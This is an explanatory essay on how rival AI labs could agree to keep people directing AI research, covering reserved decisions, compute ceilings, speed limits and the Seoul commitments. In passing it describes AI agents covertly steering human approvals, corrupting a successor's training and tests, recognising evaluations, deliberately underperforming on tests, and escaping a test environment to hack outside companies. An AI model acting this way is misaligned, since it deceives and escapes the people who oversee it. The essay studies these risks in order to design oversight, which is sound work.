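# Industry agreements to keep humans directing AI research and development

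## Why labs would need to agree on human direction together

In an industry agreement on human direction, rival AI companies would promise that people, not AI systems, will set the aims of AI research, authorize its main steps and judge its results, however much of the work AI does. The companies would be frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general AI models. They already use their own models to help build the next ones, with people still in charge. The case for an agreement rests on the worry that competition will gradually weaken human control, and that no lab can maintain it for long by itself.

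### What AI now does in the labs

AI researchers start by choosing a question, such as whether a new training method would make a model better at long tasks. They design an experiment, write the code, run it on a small model, read the results and decide whether to use the idea in the next large training run. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divided this work into more than sixty tasks, grouped into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, also proposed a scale from 0 to 5 for how far AI has taken over each task. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. At level 5 it works with little or no human involvement.

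Automated AI research means AI systems proposing, running and interpreting experiments and building new models. Labs automated coding first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, puts the share above 90% by November. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in the spring that AI was writing roughly 80% of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). At Google, AI writes 75% of new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. These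 figures are only loosely comparable, since Google's covers the whole company and much of its software has nothing to do with AI research.

Research output also doesn't necessarily grow as fast as code output. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, calculated that if coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, eight times the code would yield 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times, the research output under a standard economic model. The gain would be smaller if AI writes wordier code than people do, or code that is barely useful.

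Anthropic rated its own research on Epoch's scale and found that Claude led 26% of it by August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that the company measured. At OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) did 5.7 workdays of work for every human workday by November, up from 3.1 in August. But in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the agents' output. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes a similar split in the model's development. AI could run experiments independently within goals that people had set, but people still did most of the design of architectures and learning algorithms.

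An Anthropic project from April 2026 shows that people can set the aim of research while AI does practically all of the hands-on work, including the code. People chose the question, which was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rule. Claude agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. The score measured how much they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%, though the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. It is less clear whether this is human direction in the full sense, because the agents did not wait for anyone to authorize the intermediate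 steps.

If AI keeps taking over more of AI research, the end point is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. People sometimes use the term more loosely. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, but he was describing AI that helps researchers design, tune and debug new models. A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components were becoming automated "but humans remain involved".

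### Why keep people in charge

One reason to keep humans directing research would be that they are better at it, but that may not last. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong track and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which was shown how each session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. Human judgment is still useful here, but a lasting rule needs a stronger justification than people being better at directing research.

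The stronger argument is that flaws can pass from one model to the next. An AI agent that helps build its successor may produce some of the training data, grade some of the successor's answers and run some of the tests meant to catch faults. If that agent is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, it could skew the data or the grades so that the successor shares those goals, and spoil the tests so that nobody notices. The successor, being more capable, could then do the same thing better. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". Ordinary errors could spread the same way. A bug in a grading program could train the next model incorrectly, and that model may then write the next grading program.

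Pistillo and colleagues argue that this cycle could happen, but they give no example of it running its full course. The evidence is firmer for the part about tests. Standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish a lab's production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. If tests cannot catch a misaligned model, it matters a good deal who decides what that model builds.

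People could also lose the ability to judge the work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and its staff read about 50 of them. Human sign-off also doesn't guarantee that a person made the decision. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents had covert instructions to favor a particular option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Once AI picks the research questions too, people may no longer know which goals the research serves, let alone whether it serves them well.

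CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, records that some observers see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher and might help to solve alignment. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, warns that slower AI progress does harm, for instance by delaying medical cures. These are good arguments against stopping automated research, but much weaker arguments against human direction, which lets AI do nearly all of the work, including safety research. Human direction also differs from pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances. A lab could keep people in charge and still move very fast, though perhaps not as fast as a lab without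 human direction.

### The handicap of acting alone

The slowest stage of a process limits the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and AI now does 90 of those days' work ten times faster while people still do the other 10. The project takes 19 days. A rival that also gives AI the last 10 days' work, at the same tenfold speed, finishes in 10. If AI becomes a hundred times faster, the first lab takes 10.9 days and the rival takes 1. So the better AI gets, the further a lab falls behind by keeping people in the process. Anthropic has already reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

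It is hard to say how big the handicap is today. If Google's October finding holds elsewhere, a lab that kept people in charge would not yet be giving up much. The handicap also depends on what the rule reserves for people, since approving a handful of large decisions takes far less time than reading every change to the code. Labs do sometimes slow down on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, and OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. But a two-week pause after a public embarrassment is a smaller commitment than a standing rule that rivals do not follow.

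Many of the people who do this work think one company can't be expected to adopt a standing rule of that kind alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international effort to make pacing possible, citing "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a situation in which everyone may be safer if all labs slow down together, but any lab that slows down alone risks defeat. The labs fear that being overtaken could be permanent, because a lab whose models help to build their successors might turn a short lead into a lasting one.

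Keeping humans in charge of research at only one lab also does little for safety. Anthropic says that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a joint pause. The same applies to human direction. If a careful lab falls behind, a less careful one will build the most capable models, and the risks the careful lab wanted to avoid will arise anyway.

A lab that takes the risks seriously would therefore rather have every lab follow the rule than none, but would rather have none follow it than be the only one. Such a lab can sincerely want the rule and still refuse to go first. It might most prefer to cheat while the others comply, which is a further problem. A lab that is confident of winning, or that thinks the dangers are remote, may prefer not to be bound at all, and an agreement has to account for such labs too.

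### Ways to bind a lab, and how to judge them

The least binding commitment is a unilateral policy, a rule that a lab makes for itself. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and Kavukcuoglu has said Google will never fully drop human oversight. A lab can adopt or rewrite such a policy immediately without anyone else's consent, and the pressure to rewrite it will be greatest when a rival pulls ahead.

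A conditional commitment binds a lab only if named rivals make and keep the same promise. Anthropic has offered to slow down if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. Under such a condition, a lab need not fear being the only one bound. But the condition can also leave every lab waiting for the others, and the commitment is of little use unless each lab can tell whether the rest are complying.

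In a joint public pledge, several labs announce the same promise at once, as AI companies did at Seoul in 2024, so none has to go first. A lab that breaks the pledge faces embarrassment, and perhaps the anger of its staff, customers or government, but the other signatories cannot make it comply. Under an enforceable contract, they can take the lab to a court or an arbitrator and seek damages or an order to stop. A contract is the strongest of the four forms and needs the most precise drafting. Labs can also combine these forms, for example by signing a contract that takes effect only once a certain number of labs have signed.

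Whatever its form, the agreement has to pass four tests.

1. **Is the promise definite?** "Keeping humans in charge" could describe a researcher who chooses every experiment or an executive who approves a summary once a month. Two labs could sign the same sentence and mean different things by it.

2. **Can the other parties see a breach?** Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Human direction is harder still to check from outside, because the same experiment uses the same chips and electricity whether a person or an AI chose it.

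3. **Does a breach cost more than it gains?** If breaking the rule could win a lasting lead in AI, a fine or a bad week in the newspapers may not deter anyone.

4. **Is the agreement lawful?** The parties are competitors, and competition law is suspicious of competitors who agree to limit what they produce or develop, even when they do it for the sake of safety.

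## Defining what the labs would promise

Before rival labs can promise to keep people in charge of AI research, they need wording that they would all interpret the same way. Chinese and Western scientists made an early attempt in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the leading Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. One of the statement's five red lines is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...", including by building new systems of similar or greater ability.

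The signatories helpfully asked for human assistance as well as approval, so research in which people only approve the work would cross the red line. But they set no minimum for either. One approval could cover a single experiment or a year of automated work, and typing the opening instruction might count as assistance. The red line also concerns what a system is *able* to do. A lab can promise not to let a model build its successor unaided, but it can't easily promise that the model would be incapable of it, especially since, as IFP notes, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. The signatories knew their list was only a start and called for methods to make the red lines testable.

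The labs have not yet defined what they would promise. Anthropic is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as AI takes on more research, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that it has not named the decisions. An agreement could name them, cap AI's share of the work, limit the speed of progress, require a pause once a model reaches a certain level of ability, or only require labs to disclose what they are doing.

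### Decisions reserved for people

The most direct promise would list the decisions through which people set the aims of research, authorize its main steps and judge its results. With placeholder numbers, a clause might read:

> A named employee with the power to refuse must decide (a) the research agenda for each quarter, (b) whether to start any training run that costs more than $1 million, (c) any change to the data, grading or goals in a successor model's training, and (d) whether to accept the results of that model's safety tests. The employee must record the reasons for each decision before the work goes ahead.

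Pistillo and colleagues suggest further decisions that could be reserved for humans, such as deploying a new model inside the company and weakening the oversight of AI agents. Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes choosing the next experiment and committing large amounts of computing to a project, but it leaves out whether to relax the monitoring of agents. An agreement based on Epoch's list alone would therefore leave that decision open to AI.

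The parties could count the reserved decisions, check that each one has a named person and a dated record, and count any that an AI system made. A lab could pass these checks with very little human judgment. An agent could draft the agenda, recommend a decision and write out the reasons, and the named employee could sign a minute later. Because agents can covertly steer people's choices, that signature is weak evidence that a person made the decision. The lab could also bundle a thousand changes to a successor's training into one decision, or split a large training run into several that each fall just under the limit.

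Pistillo and colleagues propose a test for this kind of rubber-stamping. The lab would plant flawed proposals among those its agents put forward and count how many the people in charge reject. US airport security uses the same method when it projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images to measure how many they spot. The test probably overstates how well people review, because they may take more care when they suspect a test. Even so, a lab whose staff approved most of the flawed proposals could hardly claim that its staff were directing the research. As of November 2026, no lab had published a comparable test of the people who review its agents' work.

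### How many decisions people can make

The number of reserved decisions matters as much as their subject. Suppose a lab's agents propose 20,000 experiments a day and the lab has 200 researchers. If a person must approve every experiment, each researcher has to review 100 a day. Even an eight-hour day spent only on reviews leaves 4.8 minutes for each proposal, which is hardly enough to read it, let alone work out what might be wrong with it. If only the largest 1% need approval, the total falls to 200, and each researcher reviews one a day.

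One review a day is manageable, but a percentage is a poor way to set the number. If the agents become a hundred times as productive, the largest 1% will again be 20,000 experiments, and each researcher will be back to reviewing 100 a day. It would be safer to base the number on how much time the researchers have. If a proper review takes four hours and each of the 200 researchers can spare two hours a day, the lab can review 100 experiments a day. That is 0.5% of the original proposals, and it would stay at 100 even if the agents proposed more.

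An experiment's size is also an imperfect guide to its importance. One of the 19,800 experiments that nobody approves might be a change to the program that grades a successor's answers, which could take little compute but matter more than the largest run of the day. Thousands of small experiments can also together determine the direction of a research program, even though none of them individually needed permission.

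The labs should reserve a few decisions for people, mostly at the beginning and end of a project. People would choose the question and the budget, agents would run experiments within that budget, and people would decide which results go into the next model. Changes to a successor's training would need approval even if they take little compute. Since agents may try a great many such changes, it makes sense to require approval after the trials, when a change enters the main training run. In Anthropic's April project on weak AI supervisors, people chose the question and the scoring rule, so the project would have satisfied a rule like this as long as people also decided what to do with the findings.

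Checking the work afterward would not avoid the problem. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident in which automated monitors raise 5,000 alerts at a lab whose staff review about 50 records a week. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost two years. The staff could presumably work faster in an emergency, but the agents could keep acting and setting off more alerts in the meantime.

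### A ceiling on AI's share

A limit on AI's share of the research would depend heavily on what the labs count, though it looks easier to check than the quality of a human decision. The Decoder reports that AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% in the fall of 2025, and later 75%. Yet Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, which leaves only about 12% to AI alone, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The figures are compatible, since AI can write code while a person steers it, although they may not cover the same staff.

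Figures from other labs vary just as widely. OpenAI's 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday come to 85% of all workdays, while Anthropic says that Claude leads 26% of its research. If the labs agreed on a ceiling of 50% without agreeing on a measure, Anthropic would be far above it in code and well below it in AI-led research. Google's 88% seems closest to measuring human direction, but it would need a stricter definition, because a single instruction might count as steering. It also concerns changes to code, so a lab could have people steer nearly all of its code while AI chose the research questions.

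Ratios of AI effort to human effort are likely to become even less informative. When OpenAI's models resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, the small units of text that models produce. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that reading that output would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work. AI would have done practically all of the work by volume even if people had made every important choice.

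Computing power is a better thing to cap, because it limits how many experiments agents can run and how large those experiments can be. The clause could be:

> In any quarter, experiments that no person has approved may use at most 10% of the lab's research computing. The same limit applies to each line of research separately.

The parties would count chip-hours and match them to approvals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a similar design for whole training runs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Their treaty would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. It is meant to halt progress toward superintelligence, and its upper limit is below the computing used to train some existing models, so its numbers would be far too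 strict for labs that only want to keep people in charge. The three bands could still be useful if the top one required a senior person's approval instead of a ban. Scher and colleagues also warn that better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computing, so the labs would have to revise any fixed number regularly.

The sample clause includes its second sentence because an average can hide a loop that runs without people. If a lab fully automates 5 of 100 equally large projects and leaves people in charge of the rest, it can report a share of 5%, even if those five projects produce the next model. But a lab could get around both sentences by having a manager approve all of a quarter's experiments in advance in one document, so that none of the computing would count as unapproved. The ceiling therefore also needs a rule about what counts as an approval, such as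 a limit on how many experiments one approval can cover.

### A limit on the speed of progress

Labs could instead agree on how fast their models may improve, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a speed limit. One version would be:

> No lab may use or release a model that scores, on an agreed set of tests, more than ten points above the lab's best model from six months earlier.

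A limit on the pace of AI progress could give people the time they need to direct AI research. Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose release marked a large jump in hacking ability, left companies and governments with a lot to work out. IFP considers what would happen if jumps of that size came every week or every day. No review process that depends on human judgment could keep up. A fairly generous limit would prevent such frequent jumps and still allow much faster progress than today's, as IFP says of pacing in general.

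The parties would measure progress by test scores over time, and they might disagree about what the scores mean. Anthropic's own tests suggest that capabilities began improving faster with its Mythos models, whereas Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, according to IFP. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate. The results may differ partly because the groups ran their tests at different times and on different companies' models. But if specialists can't agree on whether progress has sped up, rivals with billions of dollars at stake will probably argue over whether one of them has broken the limit.

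A larger drawback is that a speed limit doesn't require people to do anything. A lab could let agents choose the questions, run the experiments and approve the results, then hold its models just under the limit and have an executive sign a certificate twice a year. It could also leave its best model untested, or train a model to do badly on the agreed tests. A speed limit is also the closest of the possible promises to an output restriction, an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce or develop. This similarity creates a legal risk that a list of reserved decisions may not.

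### A pause at a measured level of ability

Some labs think that the danger from automated research is years away, and they may refuse to accept a burden now. They might still accept one that begins only if the danger appears. IFP suggests setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encouraging labs to move resources elsewhere once they cross one. People who disagree about how far automation will go could all sign such a rule, since those who expect little would also expect never to pay for it. A clause could read:

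> If a model completes half of an agreed set of research projects, from question to conclusion, without human help, the lab will stop using it to build successors until an outside assessor confirms that the agreed safeguards work.

The agreement should use the model's success rate as its measure, and someone other than the lab should measure it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require outside testing of models above a certain amount of computing. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the deployment of a model that failed. To keep humans directing research, the test would have to come before the lab used the model for its own research, because labs tend to use their most capable models internally first.

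Labs would find a threshold familiar, because their published safety frameworks already set capability thresholds that trigger specific safeguards. But a threshold leaves everything below it unregulated. A lab whose model had a success rate of 49% could hand its whole research program to AI without breaking the clause. A lab could also keep the measured rate low by testing the model with poor tools or too little time. The model's own behavior might also distort the measurement, since Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models increasingly recognize when they are in a test and change their behavior.

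Human sign-off could also become a formality at the end of the pause. An AI system could check the safeguards and write the assessor's report, and the assessor could sign it the same afternoon. The lab would then have paused for a few hours without any person judging the safeguards. To prevent this, the clause would need to set a minimum length for the pause and specify the work people must do during it.

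### Disclosure only

The lightest obligation would let labs automate as much as they like, provided that they report it:

> Every three months, each lab will publish the level of automation for each type of research task, the amount of computing power that agents may use without approval, and every case in which an AI system made a decision that the lab had reserved for people.

Labs could report both how much they have automated and how this affects oversight. To track the effect on oversight, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies record where they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time and what AI systems have permission to do. To measure the extent of automation, it recommends tracking researcher headcount, the distribution of computing and capital's share of spending. Outsiders could estimate some of these measures, such as headcount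 and computing, from public sources, so they would not have to rely entirely on the labs.

The permissions and the high-stakes decisions are most directly related to whether humans direct the research. Headcount is easier to verify but much less informative, because a lab could employ thousands of researchers who have no say over the research.

Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring how quickly people can intervene, by adding up the time from an agent's action to the monitor's alert, from the alert to human review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A lab that reported only how fast its staff responded to alerts would have appeared to intervene quickly.

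Labs already publish some figures, but each chooses its own. Anthropic has reported levels of automation for its research as a whole. OpenAI has used the same list of tasks but reported how often agents succeed at them, not how independently they work. A shared format would let labs compare themselves with their rivals, and that alone might make some labs less afraid of falling behind.

Disclosure is a very weak form of human direction, though. A lab could comply fully by reporting truthfully that AI made every decision in the quarter, in a report that an agent compiled and an executive signed. Disclosure is more useful in support of a stronger promise, since the parties can't enforce a list of reserved decisions or a ceiling on computing without it. Only the list of reserved decisions obliges a person to decide anything, so an agreement on human direction should probably center on that list.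 A ceiling on unapproved computing would limit how much agents do between decisions, and regular disclosure would help rivals check compliance with both.

### Whether to exempt safety research

All of these promises except disclosure could slow safety research along with other AI research. The labs could exempt safety research on the grounds that it is behind and needs the help. The IDAIS signatories wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but it may be hard to find enough qualified people to spend that much well. AI agents could do a lot of the work, as they did in Anthropic's April project on a safety problem. IFP would like labs to move talent and computing from the riskiest automated research to fields such as alignment. A rule that restricted automation equally in both would make that harder.

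Judgment about alignment may be the last thing that people should delegate to AI agents. Researchers notice when an agent's proposal for speeding up training fails, because the training runs slowly, but if an agent wrongly concludes that a model is safe, they may not notice anything wrong until the model does harm. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent with power over research could approve safety experiments that waste resources, or steer the lab toward the kinds of models that are hardest to monitor. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as they automate those processes. They could hardly do so if agents both produced and judged the safety research.

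Safety research is also hard to distinguish from other research. An agent that can design experiments, repair training code and interpret results can use those skills for both. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the automated researcher that labs hope to build could invent new model designs as well as improve the alignment of its successors. Many findings also serve both purposes. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but it also makes the model a better product and research assistant. A lab near its computing limit would be tempted to call such work safety research, and outsiders would find it hard to object. METR's assessment of Anthropic was supposed to verify how much computing the company devoted to safety, but that check was dropped partway through.

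These objections are convincing against a complete exemption. They are less convincing against letting agents run the experiments, because the main danger is that AI will decide what the experiments prove. A narrower exemption could be:

> Safety experiments do not count toward the ceiling on unapproved computing until they reach a separate limit. No result may affect the training or approval of any model until a named person has accepted it.

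Agents could then test thousands of ideas for supervising stronger models, and people would still decide which ideas to trust. This would work best for problems with a clear score, like the one in Anthropic's experiment, where people can check an answer without repeating all the work behind it. The winning method in that experiment did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a high score alone would not be enough for people to accept a method. There is no agreed score for whether a model is safe enough to build its successor, so a person should decide that, even if it takes weeks.

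The labs could also check whether the exemption is achieving its purpose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies track whether automation is advancing faster in safety or capabilities research, and describes staff surveys and tests of AI's research skills as the most straightforward ways to do so. If automation kept advancing faster in capabilities research while the separate limit was in use, the parties would have good reason to suspect that some of the exempt work was not about safety, and they could lower the limit or end the exemption.

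## The Seoul commitments and the company policies that followed

Most of the leading labs have already made one joint promise about how they develop their models. They made it in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and the UK. The official text is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company then wrote its own detailed rules, so the commitments are a good test of what rivals do with a shared promise when nobody else specifies the details.

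### What the companies promised at Seoul

Each signatory promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how it chose them. It would describe the safeguards that keep risk below those thresholds, such as changing a model's behavior or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

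If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Sixteen companies signed the commitments at first. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined by February 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three of China's leading developers, did not sign.

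The promise applies to work inside a lab because it covers development as well as release. But it addresses the risk that a model poses, not who decides what research the model does. It also does not name automated AI research or any other specific danger. Two months earlier, the scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing had made self-improvement without human approval a red line. At Seoul, each company could choose its own list of risks, so a lab could keep every promise and still let AI run its whole research program.

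Each company also decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and has to explain only "how, if at all" outsiders take part. No court or committee hears complaints, and the commitments include no penalty for a breach. A signatory may also change its approach as the science develops, as long as it publicly explains why. Some laws now penalize false statements about a safety framework, but they are separate from the Seoul commitments.

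According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four developers had agreed at the previous summit, in Bletchley in 2023, to open their models to testing before release. Politico had found by late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

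### How well the companies delivered

Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the promise to check. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit, so the Seoul commitments added little to what the three most important labs had already done. Magic and Naver followed in the summer of 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published theirs in February 2025, around the deadline, and xAI published a draft that it did not replace until August.

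Nvidia's framework brought the total to twelve from twenty signatories by the end of 2025. Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute were among those that had not published one. The deadline clearly prompted several companies to publish for the first time. Twelve is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty, although a published framework may contain little.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), graded the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and governs the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any companies had quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities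 at which they would pause development, although the promise to stop was the strongest commitment they had signed. The low scores suggest that outsiders would struggle to prove a breach of the Seoul commitments, but they don't prove one themselves, because the grading was stricter than the Seoul text.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of an older set of promises. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of models before release and protection of model weights. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The researchers graded all sixteen companies on their public disclosures, using a rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights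 was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A company that had excellent security but didn't disclose it would also score zero, so a zero doesn't show whether a company broke its promise or kept it without reporting it. Rivals would have the same difficulty, and most of the sixteen companies disclosed nothing about weight security.

Labs sometimes report their own lapses. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests didn't use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but Anthropic was extending a deadline it had missed.

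### What the frameworks require when AI automates research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further than the Seoul text by setting thresholds for automated AI research. They revise their frameworks often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

| Company and version | Threshold for automated AI research | What follows |
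|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Log and monitor AI development, pursue stronger security, test alignment, publish risk reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | High: stronger security. Critical: halt further development until OpenAI has set adequate safeguards |
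| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI makes progress substantially faster than its historical rate, or could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI at similar cost | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Meta, February 2025 | None; the framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | Nothing specific to automated research |
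| xAI, August 2025 | None; the framework covers malicious use and loss of control | Nothing specific to automated research |

If automation tripled the pace of progress at every lab, the labs would respond very differently. Anthropic would be well past its threshold. OpenAI would still be below its Critical threshold, which requires a generation of progress to take a fifth of the earlier time rather than a third, and it could continue with stronger security. Meta and xAI would have no rule to apply. A promise to "follow our frameworks" would therefore commit the five companies to different things.

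None of the three thresholds triggers a rule that people must choose the research questions or authorize the main experiments. Most of the safeguards secure the model. Strong protection of the weights keeps a thief from running the model, but it does not restrict an agent the lab itself has put in charge of its research. OpenAI's halt is by far the strictest response, but it applies only at the extreme, and a lab could automate most of its research decisions before reaching that point.

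Google DeepMind's review comes closer to keeping humans in charge of research, because someone has to argue that large-scale internal use is safe before it begins. After the review, however, the framework allows the lab to let the model set the research agenda.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the chief executive and a designated safety officer to approve each risk report and decide whether development and deployment plans can go ahead. These reports appear every three to six months, so people judge the results at a very high level, with no similar judgment of the research in between. For that research, the company plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records all critical AI development and uses AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models. This monitoring could catch an agent that sabotages an experiment,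 but it wouldn't stop an agent from choosing which experiment to run.

Anthropic's policy also includes recommendations for the whole industry. Because AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessments, Anthropic recommends requiring very strong evidence and allowing for the possibility that AI has manipulated it. The recommendations do not include a requirement that a person do the assessment.

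### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals down

Several frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards because of what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows this if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

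Google DeepMind's February 2025 version included a looser condition under which its use of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta built a comparison with rivals into its thresholds, which apply to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it and may not cross the threshold.

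Clauses like these can spread a relaxation from one company to the next. For example, three labs might have safeguards rated 9 out of 10 when a fourth, which has promised nothing, releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. The first lab, with a clause like OpenAI's, could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the fourth. The second, with a clause like Google's, could then drop to 4 because two of its three rivals no longer have similar protections. The third could cite all the others and do the same. All three would have cut their safeguards by more than half without breaking their own policies. OpenAI's test of overall risk should slow this down, but OpenAI applies the test itself, and as more labs relax, it becomes easier to conclude that one more will make little difference.

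Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 in response to the same problem. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause, and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from more demanding recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

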